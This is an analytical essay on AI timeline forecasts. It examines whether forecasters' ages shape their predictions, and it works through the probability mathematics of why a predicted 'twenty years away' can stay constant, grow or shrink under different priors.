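Published predictions come from people who chose to make them in different decades. Surveys avoid this weakness because everyone answers at about the same time, including people who would never have announced a date.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) compares AI researchers' forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Seniority, measured in years since starting a PhD, is a rough substitute for age. Researchers one standard deviation more senior expected a wait about 10% longer, with a margin of error from 15% shorter to 42% longer. Under the strong claim, more senior researchers should expect a shorter wait. If the typical respondent was in their early thirties and seniority had a standard deviation of eight years, the wait should have been about 17% shorter, only just outside the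 margin. Most of the researchers were too early in their careers for a sharp test.

Where researchers had studied mattered much more. Those with undergraduate degrees from North America expected a wait nearly three times as long as those with degrees from Asia, after allowing for seniority and the other factors in the analysis. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar analysis of a 2019 survey, with experience measured in years since the undergraduate degree. This time the more experienced researchers tended to expect shorter waits, as the strong claim predicts, but the effect was small enough to be due to chance.

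The wording of the question also changes the answers too much for lifespan to be the main influence. In a 2023 survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers who named the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving gave a date 17 years away. Those who instead gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away. If researchers had based their predictions on their own lifespans, both groups should have given similar dates.

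The newest test, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025), surveyed 1,026 Swedish adults in 2024 about six possible effects of AI and asked those who expected an effect when it would come. Older people tended to expect all six sooner, but most of the correlations with age were tiny.

| Development | Correlation between age and expected wait |
|---|---|
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | −0.19 |
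| Large increase in unemployment | −0.13 |
| AI doing all jobs as well as people | −0.12 |
| Large deterioration of democracy | −0.07 |
| Major medical breakthroughs | −0.07 |
| Large improvement in living standards | −0.04 |

Only the correlations for superintelligence and unemployment were statistically significant, and people would not hope to live to see either. Medical breakthroughs are the most likely of the six to save an old person's life, yet age made almost no difference to when people expected them. Wishful thinking about death should have produced the opposite pattern. Knowledge may explain part of the result for superintelligence, since older people rated their knowledge of AI lower, and people who rated their knowledge lower expected superintelligence sooner.

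The highest answer on the Swedish scale was "more than 20 years", so a thirty-year-old who expected AI in 25 years would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 50. But if the strong claim were true, nearly everyone under 60 should have chosen that answer. People under 45 alone made up about a third of the sample, yet only about a fifth of all respondents who gave a date for AI doing all jobs chose "more than 20 years". For medical breakthroughs, the share was one in twenty. Most young people who expected these developments expected them decades before their own deaths.

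The weak claim fits the same survey poorly for a different reason. About 72% of respondents thought AI would never do all jobs as well as people, so at most 28% can have expected to live to see it. Fors Connolly and colleagues note that people would probably have been less sceptical if asked about tasks instead of jobs. Among those who gave a date, the weak claim holds for almost everyone who is not old, as it would in any group that expected such AI within twenty years.

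80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews expert forecasts from five groups and finds that all five have shortened their estimates in recent years. A forty-year-old who used to say 2060 and now says 2035 has predicted AI within their own lifetime both times, but the date has moved from near the end of an eighty-year life to the middle of it. As estimates shorten, more people predict AI within their lifetimes, and the fact that they do becomes weaker evidence of why they chose their dates.

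### Data that would separate the explanations

A better survey would ask people from their twenties to their eighties the same question, with no upper limit on the answer, and also ask how long they expect to live. It would compare predictions for a technology that might save their lives, such as uploading, with predictions for one that would not. If people choose dates that would let them survive, the predicted wait for uploading should fall by about a year for each year of age, and the wait for the other technology should fall much less. If people just tend to say "twenty years", the predicted wait for both technologies should be the same at every age.

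Repeated forecasts from one person would also help distinguish the strong claim from a habit of saying "twenty years". A person's expected year of death changes little as they grow older, so under the strong claim their predicted date for AI should change little too, whereas the habit would move it a year later each year. Moravec's forecast of 2028, the year he would turn 80, fits the strong claim well, but his later forecast of 2050 does not, because he would be 102.

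## When a constant expected wait is coherent

For some priors, Bayes' rule requires a forecaster to say "twenty years" every year, even though that forecaster seems to be learning nothing. Statisticians worked out which priors these are while studying how long machines and people last. Their results apply here because the wait for a part to fail has the same mathematics as the wait for a technology to arrive. Statisticians call the mean remaining wait m(t) the "mean residual life", or "remaining life expectancy" when the subject is a person. Suppose for now that the forecaster's only news each year is that human-level AI has not arrived.

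### How the expected wait changes

At the outset, the mean wait equals the area under the survival function S. The forecaster will spend the tenth year waiting only if the event has not happened by then, so that year adds its survival probability to the average, and so does every other year. At a later time t, the forecaster counts only the area still ahead and divides it by S(t), the probability of having got this far without the event:

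m(t) = A(t) / S(t), where A(t) is the area under S from t onwards.

As t advances, A shrinks at the rate S(t), so A′ = −S. The hazard rate is h = −S′/S. Differentiating the quotient gives

m′(t) = A′/S − A·S′/S² = h(t)m(t) − 1.

The −1 accounts for the passage of time, since each year that passes brings every possible date a year closer. The other term comes from ruling out dates that have passed without the event. Over a short period d, the event has a chance h(t)d of happening, and the expected wait m(t) counts that possibility as a wait of almost zero. If the event does not happen, the forecaster drops that possibility, which raises the average of the remaining waits by about h(t)m(t)d.

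Guess and Proschan (1985), in *Mean Residual Life*, state this equation for lifetimes in general. The expected arrival date, t + m(t), changes at the rate 1 + m′(t) = h(t)m(t). Neither factor can be negative, so a coherent expected date never moves earlier if the only new information is that AI has not arrived. Guess and Proschan list the requirement that t + m(t) never decrease among the conditions a function must meet to be a mean remaining wait.

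For example, the forecaster with ten tickets has an expected date of 2031 in 2000. If AI has not arrived, that date moves to 2040 in 2010 and to 2055 in 2020. Once only the two tickets for 2080 remain, it stays at 2080, because the hazard is zero until then. A forecaster whose expected date moves earlier must have learned something other than the continued absence of AI, or have reasoned incoherently. Waiting alone therefore cannot explain the recent shift of expert forecasts from mid-century toward the near term.

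The product h(t)m(t) determines how fast the date recedes. If the product is zero, the date is fixed. If it is between zero and one, the date moves later but the wait still shrinks. The wait is constant if the product is one and grows if it is above one.

Figures for Swedish girls and women in 1751, used in *Survival as a function of life expectancy* (Finkelstein and Vaupel, 2009), show how large the product can get. A newborn girl could expect to live 39.9 years, and the death rate in infancy was about 0.21 per year, so the product was about 8.5. Her expected age at death therefore rose at first by more than eight years per year of life. A girl who reached five could expect another 50.4 years, which puts her death at 55 instead of 40. Both figures come from one unchanging life table, so the estimate rose only because she had survived.

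### Why only one distribution keeps the mean constant

Suppose that the mean remaining wait has the same value μ at every time. Then m′(t) is zero, so h(t)μ = 1 and the hazard rate is always 1/μ. The hazard rate is also the speed at which the logarithm of S falls. That logarithm starts at zero, because S(0) = 1, so it must equal −t/μ, and

S(t) = e^(−t/μ).

This is the exponential distribution. Its mean wait is constant because the area under the survival curve beyond t is μe^(−t/μ), and dividing that by S(t) = e^(−t/μ) leaves μ.

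The proof takes for granted that a hazard rate exists at every moment, which is false for a prior made of tickets with set dates. Finkelstein and Vaupel give a formula that does without the assumption and recovers the whole survival function from the mean remaining wait:

S(t) = [m(0)/m(t)] × exp(−∫₀ᵗ du/m(u)).

If m is always μ, the fraction in front is 1 and the integral is t/μ, which gives the exponential again. The formula also means that two different priors cannot have the same mean remaining wait at all times. *Testing Exponentiality Versus a Trend Change in Mean Residual Life* (Guess, Hollander and Proschan, 1986) therefore treats "constant mean remaining life" and "exponential" as one hypothesis.

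The result concerns a wait that stays constant forever, but any real series of forecasts covers only a few decades. Suppose somebody's expected wait was twenty years throughout the period from 1960 to 2020. By the same argument, their hazard rate was 1/20 per year during that period. Their beliefs about later years could be anything that gave an expected wait of twenty years in 2020. For example, they might have been certain that AI would arrive in 2040 if it had not come by 2020, and would then say "ten years" in 2030.

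### A twenty-year mean, one year at a time

With a constant mean wait of twenty years, the hazard rate is 0.05 per year. The probability that AI arrives within the next year is 1 − e^(−1/20), or about 4.9%. If it does not, the mean wait is still twenty years, and the expected date has moved from year 20 to year 21.

The forecaster knows in advance that next year's date will probably be later than this year's, at odds of more than nineteen to one. Changing the estimate to "year 21" now to allow for that delay would ignore the small chance that the date will instead move much earlier.

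| During the next year | Probability | Arrival date, actual or expected | Change from year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives | 4.9% | Year 0.5, on average | 19.5 years earlier |
| AI does not arrive | 95.1% | Year 21 | 1 year later |

The average of the two dates, weighted by their probabilities, is year 20, because a 95.1% chance of moving one year later balances a 4.9% chance of moving 19.5 years earlier. No correction made today would make the forecast more accurate on average, so the drift is not a predictable error.

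Anyone who reviews a series of forecasts before AI has arrived sees only the bottom row of the table, repeated. There is a 37% chance that AI has still not arrived after twenty years, and in that case the expected date has moved from year 20 to year 40. A coherent forecaster of this kind will have produced a receding date in every case where the event has not happened, so a receding date does not by itself show bias. A larger record could show bias. If the forecaster had given the same twenty-year mean for a hundred unrelated technologies, about 63 of them should have arrived within twenty years, and if none had, the assumed hazard rate was almost certainly too high.

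The distribution behind this constant mean is an odd one for a person to hold. The next year is always the most likely one for AI to arrive, with a probability of 4.9%, compared with 1.9% for the twentieth year from now. There is an even chance that AI will arrive within fourteen years, which is less than the mean of twenty because a few very long waits pull the mean up. Most people who say "about twenty years" probably picture something closer to a peak around the twentieth year, with little chance of AI next year.

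Vinge did not have an exponential distribution in mind when he gave thirty years in 1993. An exponential with that mean puts 33% of the probability before 2005 and 29% after 2030, so AI would have been more likely to arrive outside the range he expected than inside it. We can ask a forecaster who defends a constant expected wait for the probability of AI in the coming year. If the mean is twenty years, the answer must be about 5%, and must have been about 5% in every earlier year.

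### A constant median allows more

Published forecasts of AI are mostly medians. Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, complains that dates by which there is a 50% chance of AI "seem to be the default" and would prefer the date by which there is a 10% chance. Medians are less sensitive than means to very distant dates. Franco-Pereira, Lillo and colleagues (2008), in *Percentile Residual Life Orders*, give a similar reason for using medians with survival data, where one very long survivor can markedly change an estimated mean.

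Write q(t) for the median remaining wait. By definition, the probability of getting from t to t + q(t) without the event is one half, so S(t + q(t)) = S(t)/2. If the median is always c years, then

S(t + c) = S(t)/2 for every t.

The exponential S(t) = 2^(−t/c) satisfies this condition, with c as its half-life, as for a radioactive atom, but other distributions do too. For any solution S, the product p(t) = 2^(t/c) S(t) repeats every c years, because moving c years ahead doubles 2^(t/c) and halves S. Every solution is therefore 2^(−t/c) times a function that repeats every c years. Conversely, any such product that starts at 1 and always falls has a constant median. Lin (1994), in *A note on distributions having the almost-lack-of-memory property*, solved a more general version of the equation and found that the shape over the first c years can be chosen freely and then repeats on a smaller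 and smaller scale.

This is easier to see with a prior that assigns a probability to each decade. In the following example, the forecaster spreads each decade's probability evenly over its ten years.

| Decade | Probability of arrival | Chance of arrival if AI has not come before | Mean wait at the start | Median wait at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 5% | 34 years | 20 years |
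| Second | 45% | 47% | 25.5 years | 20 years |
| Third | 2.5% | 5% | 34 years | 20 years |
| Fourth | 22.5% | 47% | 25.5 years | 20 years |

This forecaster always says "twenty years" but thinks AI is very unlikely to arrive in one decade and almost 50% likely to arrive in the next. The mean wait rises and falls, because only an exponential distribution keeps it constant.

A smooth example is S(t) = 2^(−t/c) × [1 + 0.1 sin(2πt/c)]. With c = 20, the median wait is always twenty years, but the hazard rate swings between about 0.3% and 6.6% per year, and the mean wait between about 26 and 32 years. The sine wave causes these swings even though it never changes the survival probability by more than a tenth. If the wave were much larger, S would sometimes rise, which a survival probability cannot do.

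*Why We Need Probability Distributions With Periodic Failure Rates* (Dimitrov, 2017) gives hurricanes and forest fires, which are seasonal, as examples of events with repeating hazard rates. For AI one could imagine regular booms and winters, but the cycle would have to repeat exactly every c years, matching the median wait, and nobody has a reason to expect that. Still, because repeating hazard rates can also produce a constant median, we cannot infer from a constant median that the forecaster has a constant hazard rate, or what chance they give to next year. *On the median residual lifetime and its aging properties* (Lillo, 2005) makes the general point that the mean remaining wait determines a distribution uniquely, while the median remaining wait does not.

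If the wait until a 25% chance of arrival is also constant, the forecaster's distribution must be exponential. The survival probability then falls by a quarter over one fixed interval and by half over another, so the function p(t) has to repeat at both intervals. The ratio of the shorter interval to the longer is irrational (about 0.415), and a survival function can meet both conditions only if p(t) is constant. With a median of twenty years, the 25% date must always be 8.3 years away.

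### What changes when the forecast is a median

The median date also never moves earlier when the only news is that AI has not arrived. Differentiating S(t + q(t)) = S(t)/2 shows that it moves later at the rate h(t)/h(t + q(t)), the hazard rate now divided by the hazard rate at the median date. The median wait therefore holds steady whenever those two hazard rates are equal, whatever happens to the hazard rate in between. The mean wait holds steady only when the present hazard rate equals 1/m(t), which depends on the hazard rate at all future times.

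The median wait can stay roughly steady for a while even when the hazard rate is not constant. The philosopher Toby Ord describes a real example in *Broad Timelines* (2026), a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later, so his median is around 2031. If it has not arrived by January 2029, 72% of the probability is left. Half of that is 36%, slightly more than the 35% for the next term, so the median moves to just after January 2033. If it still has not arrived by then, the median moves beyond January 2037. The median wait would be about five years in 2026, a little over four in 2029 and more than four in 2033. But the chance of arrival during a full term, given that AI has not come before, drops from 49% in the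 next term to 35% in the one after, so the hazard rate is not constant.

The argument about predictable drift also has to change for medians, because a forecaster's current median, unlike the mean, need not equal the average of its possible later values. If the forecast is an exponential distribution with a median of twenty years, the chance of arrival in the next year is 3.4%, and otherwise the median date moves to year 21. The weighted average is about year 20.3, so a coherent forecaster can expect the median date to slip by an average of 0.3 years over the next year. An average slip of that size across many median forecasts, including those for events that did happen, would not be evidence of an error.

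The forecaster's probability that AI arrives by a fixed date must equal the average of its possible later values, weighted by their likelihood. The forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI arrives by year 20. There is a 96.6% chance that the first year passes without AI, which lowers the probability to 48.2%, and a 3.4% chance that AI arrives that year, which raises it to 100%. The weighted average is 50%. A critic who suspects that somebody's median keeps moving later for no good reason should therefore ask for the probability of AI by, say, 2040, and follow it from year to year.

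### The price of constancy

An exponential forecaster learns nothing about the remaining wait from a year without AI. This is reasonable for a radioactive atom, because physicists have measured the decay rate on enormous numbers of identical atoms, and an old atom is no different from a new one. Even with far fewer cases, data can show that a hazard is not constant. In *Estimation of Mean Residual Life*, Hall and Wellner could reject a constant mean remaining life for one group of 72 guinea pigs infected with tuberculosis. Human-level AI will arrive for the first time only once, so no forecaster can measure its rate this way, yet the expected wait stays constant only if the forecaster is certain of that rate.

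The length of the wait so far counts against that certainty. Serious attempts to build AI arguably began in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth Conference, which Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* offers as a possible starting point. If the mean wait has been twenty years all along, the probability of the seventy years since then passing without arrival is e^(−70/20), or about 3%. If the median has been twenty years, it is 2^(−70/20), or about 9%. The second figure also holds for every prior with a repeating wave, with a modest adjustment because seventy years is three and a half cycles, so the wave may be at a different point from where it began.

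Someone who was certain in 1956 that the mean wait was twenty years can coherently put seventy years without human-level AI, a 3% event, down to bad luck. But a mean wait of a hundred years would have given those seventy years a probability of 50%, about sixteen times as high. Anyone who had given slower rates even a little weight would by now give them much more. The forecaster with the constant wait gave them zero weight, and under Bayes' rule zero stays at zero. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* instead treats the yearly chance as unknown and lowers its estimate with each failure, so the expected wait is not constant.

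The possibility that AI never arrives causes the same problem. With a constant median, the survival probability halves every c years and approaches zero, so "never" has zero probability. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives "never" a 10% chance and spreads the other 90% exponentially with a half-life of twenty years. After about 63 years without AI, the 90% has shrunk to 10%, so "never" is as likely as all the remaining arrival dates combined, and from then on the forecast has no median date.

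A defender of "twenty years" might reply that the constant hazard rate should start later than 1956, since the computers of that time had no chance of matching people. If the hazard rate was zero until 2010 and 0.05 per year afterwards, the sixteen years since then had a 45% chance of passing without AI, so its absence would be unsurprising. But the expected date doesn't change while the hazard rate is zero. Someone with this prior would have said "2030" in 1960, 1980 and 2000, and would have started saying "twenty years" every year only in 2010.

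## How the shape of the prior decides whether the wait shrinks, holds or grows

Priors with the same twenty-year mean can lead to quite different forecasts later. The table compares four such priors after twenty years in which human-level AI does not arrive and the forecaster learns nothing else.

| Prior with a 20-year mean | Chance of 20 years without AI | Mean wait after 20 years | Median wait at the start | Median wait after 20 years |
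|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 10 years | 50% | 8 years | 20 years | 6.7 years |
| Two hidden stages of ten years each | 41% | 13.3 years | 16.8 years | 9.7 years |
| Exponential | 37% | 20 years | 13.9 years | 13.9 years |
| Constant but unknown hazard rate | 25% | 40 years | 8.3 years | 16.6 years |

All four forecasters initially expect AI in year 20. Twenty years later they expect it in years 28, 33, 40 and 60, and each has updated correctly.

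### A peak in the twentieth year

The normal distribution, or bell curve, matches the common picture of a peak around year 20. With a standard deviation of 10 years, it gives roughly a two-thirds chance of arrival between years 10 and 30. If twenty years pass without human-level AI, only the right half of the curve remains, and the expected wait from then is 10 × √(2/π), or about 8 years. Someone with this prior who says "twenty years" again in year 20 must have other evidence that arrival is further off, or their estimates are incoherent.

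Even here the expected date slips by 8 years. In year 20 the hazard rate is about 8% per year and the mean wait is about 8 years, so the expected date is still receding by 0.64 years per year.

A bell-curve prior leaves very little probability for long delays. If a forecaster had adopted one in 1956, the chance of seventy years without human-level AI would have been about one in 3.5 million. The mean remaining wait would have been 2.8 years in 2006, 2.3 years in 2016 and 1.9 years in 2026, so a forecaster who kept this prior would have predicted AI in "two or three years" for two decades.

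### Stages that the forecaster can or cannot see

Suppose that building human-level AI takes a theoretical breakthrough and then a period of engineering. Each stage takes ten years on average and has a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per year while it is under way. If nobody can tell when the breakthrough has happened, the forecaster has to weigh two possibilities after twenty silent years. The chance that neither stage has finished by then is e^(−2), or 13.5%, and the chance that only the first has finished is twice that. The odds are therefore one to two, and the mean wait is

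(1/3 × 20) + (2/3 × 10) = 13.3 years.

The total time has a gamma distribution, and its mean remaining wait after t years is 10(t + 20)/(t + 10). The wait starts at 20 years and falls towards ten as the forecaster grows more confident that the first stage is over. It never falls below ten because the second stage always has ten years left on average. Hall and Wellner found that a curve of this form fitted data on 107 tractor brakes reasonably well.

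If everyone can see the breakthrough when it comes, the mean wait instead stays at 20 years until the first stage is finished, even if that takes forty years. It drops to ten years on the day of the breakthrough and stays there until AI arrives. More stages make the drops smaller. With ten visible stages averaging two years each, the forecast starts at 20 years and falls by two each time researchers finish a stage.

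If the path to human-level AI has visible stages, a forecaster can reasonably defend saying "twenty years" in both 1990 and 2010 by arguing that the field was stuck on the same problem throughout. This defence fails if the forecaster also says that researchers made great progress in those two decades. Each finished stage should have shortened the wait, unless people also discovered new stages or found the remaining ones harder than expected.

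### Learning the hazard rate

The exponential forecaster is certain of the hazard rate. A more modest forecaster might think that the rate is constant but unknown, and spread their belief about it over a gamma distribution. For the last row of the table, this has shape 2 and a scale of 20 years. Writing λ for the hazard rate and β for the 20 years, the density is

g(λ) = β²λe^(−βλ).

For any particular λ, the chance of no AI by time t is e^(−λt). Averaging over λ gives

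S(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) β²λe^(−βλ) dλ = β²/(β + t)².

The area under this curve from t onwards is β²/(β + t), and dividing it by S(t) gives the mean remaining wait:

m(t) = β + t.

The expected wait starts at 20 years and grows by one year per year, so the expected date recedes by two years every year. By 2026, a forecaster who began with this prior in 1956 would expect to wait another 90 years.

The wait grows because each year without human-level AI shifts the forecaster's beliefs toward lower hazard rates. The average estimate of the rate is 2/(β + t), which falls from 10% per year at the start to 5% after twenty years. The expected wait at the start is longer than the ten years a known 10% rate would give, because the forecaster averages the waits over all possible rates, and the low rates bring very long waits.

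How fast the wait grows depends on how unsure the forecaster was. With a shape of 11 and a scale of 200 years, the mean wait also starts at 20 years, but the forecaster has a much firmer opinion about the rate, and twenty silent years lengthen the wait only to 22. In general, for shape k,

m(t) = (β + t)/(k − 1), and the median wait is (β + t)(2^(1/k) − 1).

The mean is infinite if k is 1 or less, but the median exists for every k and grows linearly. Schmittlein and Morrison (1981), in *The Median Residual Lifetime*, give the converse theorem that a gamma mixture of exponentials is the only distribution whose median wait grows linearly. They illustrate it with data on how long strikes last.

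The theorem needs a condition that rules out repeating waves like those that can accompany a constant median. Multiplying S(t) by a small wave that repeats each time β + t grows by a factor of 2^(1/k) leaves the median wait the same as it would be without the wave. But for a smooth prior without such waves, a median wait that grows by the same amount each year is a sign that the forecaster is learning an unknown hazard rate.

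### Growing effort on a problem of unknown difficulty

So far the hazard rate has depended only on time. But building AI takes work, and the amount of work people put in has changed enormously since 1956. A more realistic prior is therefore one over the total effort that human-level AI requires.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers problems whose difficulty we cannot guess even to within a factor of ten. If we have no idea of the scale, the prior should look the same at every scale, which leads to a power law. Let D be the required effort, z the total effort that people have spent so far, and z₀ the total when the forecast begins. Then

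P(D > z) = (z₀/z)^α,

where a larger α means a better chance of finishing soon. After z units without success, the chance that the next unit succeeds is α/z. The thousandth researcher-year is therefore ten times as likely to succeed as the ten-thousandth, given that all the earlier ones failed.

Now suppose that total effort grows exponentially at rate g, so that z = z₀e^(gt). Substituting this into the power law gives

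S(t) = (z₀/z₀e^(gt))^α = e^(−αgt).

This is an exponential distribution with a mean wait of 1/(αg). Each unit of effort becomes less likely to succeed, but people add proportionally more units each year, and the two effects cancel exactly. A forecaster with a scale-free prior who watches a field grow at a steady percentage should therefore give the same horizon every year. Unlike the exponential forecaster in the previous section, this one need not start by assuming that AI has a constant chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already.

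When α is 1, the chance that human-level AI has not arrived halves each time total effort doubles. The median wait is therefore the time until the next doubling. If that doubling is twenty years away, the median wait is twenty years.

- If people work at a steady pace, they will need forty years for the doubling after that, so the median wait grows from 20 years to 40.
- If effort grows exponentially, every doubling takes twenty years and the median wait stays at 20.
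- If growth accelerates, so that the second doubling takes ten years and the third takes five, the median wait shrinks from 20 years to 10 and then to 5.

The same comparison holds for other values of α. When total effort grows exponentially, the median wait is constant and equals the doubling time divided by α. The wait stays constant only if effort keeps growing by the same percentage each year. If the research workforce gains the same number of people each year, total effort grows roughly as the square of time and the wait still lengthens.

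We can put rough numbers on this using a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson's preferred measure of growth in AI research was the number of peer-reviewed papers, which rose by 11.4% a year over two decades. If total research effort grew equally fast, it doubled every 6.4 years. A constant median wait of twenty years then requires α to be about 0.32, which means a 20% chance of AI with each doubling of research.

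Effort can also mean the computing power used to train the largest AI system. Davidson assumed that developers used one dollar's worth in 1956. By 2020 the price of computing had fallen by 11 powers of ten, and training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million. Together, these changes imply that the computing power used grew by nearly 18 powers of ten, or one doubling every 13 months. At that rate, a twenty-year median implies about a 4% chance of reaching human-level AI with each doubling.

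But computing power did not grow at a steady pace. Between 2012 and 2018, spending on the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years, enough to double their computing power about every seven months even if chips had not become cheaper. A forecaster who kept the 4% per doubling and expected that pace to continue would have cut the median wait from twenty years to about eleven. Accelerating effort is therefore one coherent reason for the wait to shrink, and it may explain part of the recent fall in real forecasts.

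AI could also speed up the research that produces it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a later model by Davidson in which AI systems take over a growing share of research tasks and so add to the research effort. With the settings Davidson chose when he built it, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Cotra's report, which estimated the training requirement the same way but did not model this feedback, had given about 2050.

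Mathematics offers a little evidence that growing effort can cancel out rising difficulty. According to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, mathematicians have proved a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while their numbers grew roughly exponentially. With a fixed number of mathematicians, we would expect the percentage to fall, because the easy conjectures would be proved first. The comparison is loose, since the total number of mathematicians is a poor guide to how many work on any given conjecture.

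Cotton-Barratt notes two problems with the power law. It always leaves a real chance of success in the next minute, even though we may be confident that we are not that close, and it implies that every problem is solvable. He suggests an approximation that sets a smallest and a largest plausible effort and makes success equally likely in each doubling between them. If effort grows exponentially, success is then equally likely in every year between the two limits. If the limits fall in years 0 and 40, the mean wait starts at 20 years and falls to 10 after twenty years without success. The wait therefore stays constant only if we have no upper limit in mind. Anyone who believes that some known amount of computing power would certainly be enough should expect the wait to shrink.

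Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had earlier proposed a power law for a different event. According to MIRI's *New Paper*, they were predicting when people will first have a clear idea of how much progress human-level AI still requires. This suggests a forecast in two parts. Until people have that clear idea, the expected wait for it can grow. Once they can see the remaining stages, the expected wait for human-level AI falls as researchers complete them.

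### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's own forecast combines growing effort with an unknown chance of success. He imagined someone isolated since 1956 who received only annual figures on research and computing, and the news that nobody had yet built human-level AI. He defines human-level AI as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. Each year, or each increase in effort, counts as a trial that either succeeds or fails.

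The simplest version uses Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, which starts by treating every possible chance of success as equally likely. After 64 failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 66, and the chance by 2036 is 20%. Applied in 1956, the same rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson considered this absurd. He replaced the 50% with a probability based on comparable projects, such as 11 ambitious technologies that took a median of 75 years to develop. His central figure for the first year was 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

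Another setting, the number of "virtual successes", controls how fast the forecaster learns. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the probability after n failures is

1/(N + n/v).

Suppose the initial chance is 1 in 100. With one virtual success, a hundred failures reduce it to 1 in 200. With ten, they reduce it only to 1 in 110, because the forecaster was already fairly sure of the rate. A very large number of virtual successes would keep the chance nearly constant, as in an exponential prior. Davidson preferred a number between 0.5 and 1, which makes failures count heavily.

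With one virtual success, the median wait starts at N − 1 trials, and each failure adds one trial. If the chance of success in the first year is 1 in 300 (N = 300), a forecaster would have given a median wait of 299 years in 1956 and would give 369 years in 2026. The median wait also grows by one year each year under a gamma prior with shape 1.

To allow for growing effort, Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years. If research grows exponentially, each year contains the same number of trials, which would keep the horizon constant under a power law with a known α. But Davidson treated the chance per trial as unknown, so each failure lowers the estimate and the horizon still grows. Faster growth in research shortens the waits but doesn't stop them from lengthening over time. His central estimates for AI by 2036 were 4% when a trial was a calendar year, 8% for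 researcher-years and 15% for computing power.

The starting date matters mainly to optimists. With a first-year chance of 1 in 50, counting trials from 1956 gives a 12% chance of human-level AI by 2036, while counting from 2000 gives 19%, because there are fewer failures to learn from. With a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000, both dates give 1.5%, because someone who never expected quick success learns little from its absence.

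Davidson also tested a version with hidden steps of unknown difficulty. The yearly chance of success starts very low, since nobody can complete all the steps in the first few years, then rises to a peak and slowly declines. At first the forecaster mostly learns that the early steps have had time to finish, and later that the steps must be hard. Davidson set a ten-step version and the simple version to give the same probability of success within a century, and the ten-step version's yearly chance became the higher of the two after about fifty years. The horizon in such a model can shrink for decades and then grow.

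After weighing these versions and allowing some initial probability that AI is impossible, Davidson arrived at an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Epoch AI puts the date when his combined distribution reaches 10% at about 2044 and its median sometime after 2100, so the prior does not produce the familiar twenty-year estimate. It also leaves out how capable existing AI systems are, which Davidson acknowledged may be the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this omission made the prior's near-term probabilities too high. The gap between those systems and human-level AI has narrowed a great deal since, so a forecaster who still used the prior unchanged in 2026 would be ignoring most of what the field has learned.

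### Gott's rule and the Lindy effect

J. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist, proposed predicting how long something will last from its age alone. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that there was nothing special about the moment of his visit. That gave a 50% chance that he was seeing the wall in the middle half of its existence, in which case it would last another third to three times its age, or 2⅔ to 24 more years. It fell twenty years later. He published the general argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) and applied it there to the survival of our species.

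The rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + Y) that something will last at least another Y times its present age. Here, that would be the period without human-level AI. Counting from 1956, that period was 20 years old in 1976, so the median forecast was another 20 years. In 2026 the median is another 70 years, with a 95% range of 1.8 to 2,730 years. The median wait grows by one year per year. Steady effort on a problem with power-law difficulty and α = 1 gives the same formula.

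Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports several tests of his 95% limits. He recorded the ages of all 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway on the day his 1993 paper appeared. Forty had since closed, all within the limits. For the 313 national leaders in power that day, the limits were right in 295 of the 312 cases he counted as decided, or 94.6%.

The physicist Carlton Caves accepts that such success rates are possible but denies that they justify a prediction about a particular case. Caves (2008) explains in *Predicting future duration from present age* that the rule holds for a large group of things that we meet at random moments, as long as we do not know their ages. Half of them are in the first half of their existence. Once we learn that something is t years old, we should update the prior for its duration in the usual way. The probability of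 lasting another Yt years is then S((1 + Y)t)/S(t), which agrees with Gott's formula for only one prior.

Gott expected his limits to hold for most of 24 dogs owned by members of Caves's department, but warned against applying them only to the youngest or the oldest. Yet anyone who knows a dog's age knows whether it is one of the youngest. Under the rule, a one-month-old puppy has an even chance of dying within the next month, and a 14-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 28. These errors can balance across the whole group, leaving the overall success rate intact.

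Gott's reply uses a deliberately vague prior. A traveller in an unfamiliar town sees a tram numbered 100 and wonders how many trams there are. If the prior for the total, n, is proportional to 1/n, and the chance of seeing any particular tram is 1/n, the posterior is proportional to 1/n² for totals of at least 100, which gives an even chance that there are 200 or more. The same calculation for durations yields Gott's rule. Critics answer that we are also more likely to come across a long-lasting phenomenon than a brief one, which cancels the second factor of 1/n and leaves only the prior. Gott accepts this when the prior comes from data, but not when it is vague.

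Both sides agree that better information, where it exists, should replace the rule, and Caves would use the rule only for phenomena with no identifiable time scale. AI research has identifiable time scales, including the growth rates of computing power and of the research workforce. The present may also be a special time. Gott would not apply the rule at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. Similarly, people may ask about AI timelines because AI has just advanced.

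A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* turned this last point into a forecast. If the number of people interested in the question grows exponentially, half of them live within the last doubling time before AI arrives. A random member of this group should therefore expect AI about one doubling time from now, whatever year they ask. Counting people instead of years replaces Gott's growing horizon with a constant one. The argument still depends on treating oneself as a random draw, so Caves's objection applies to it too.

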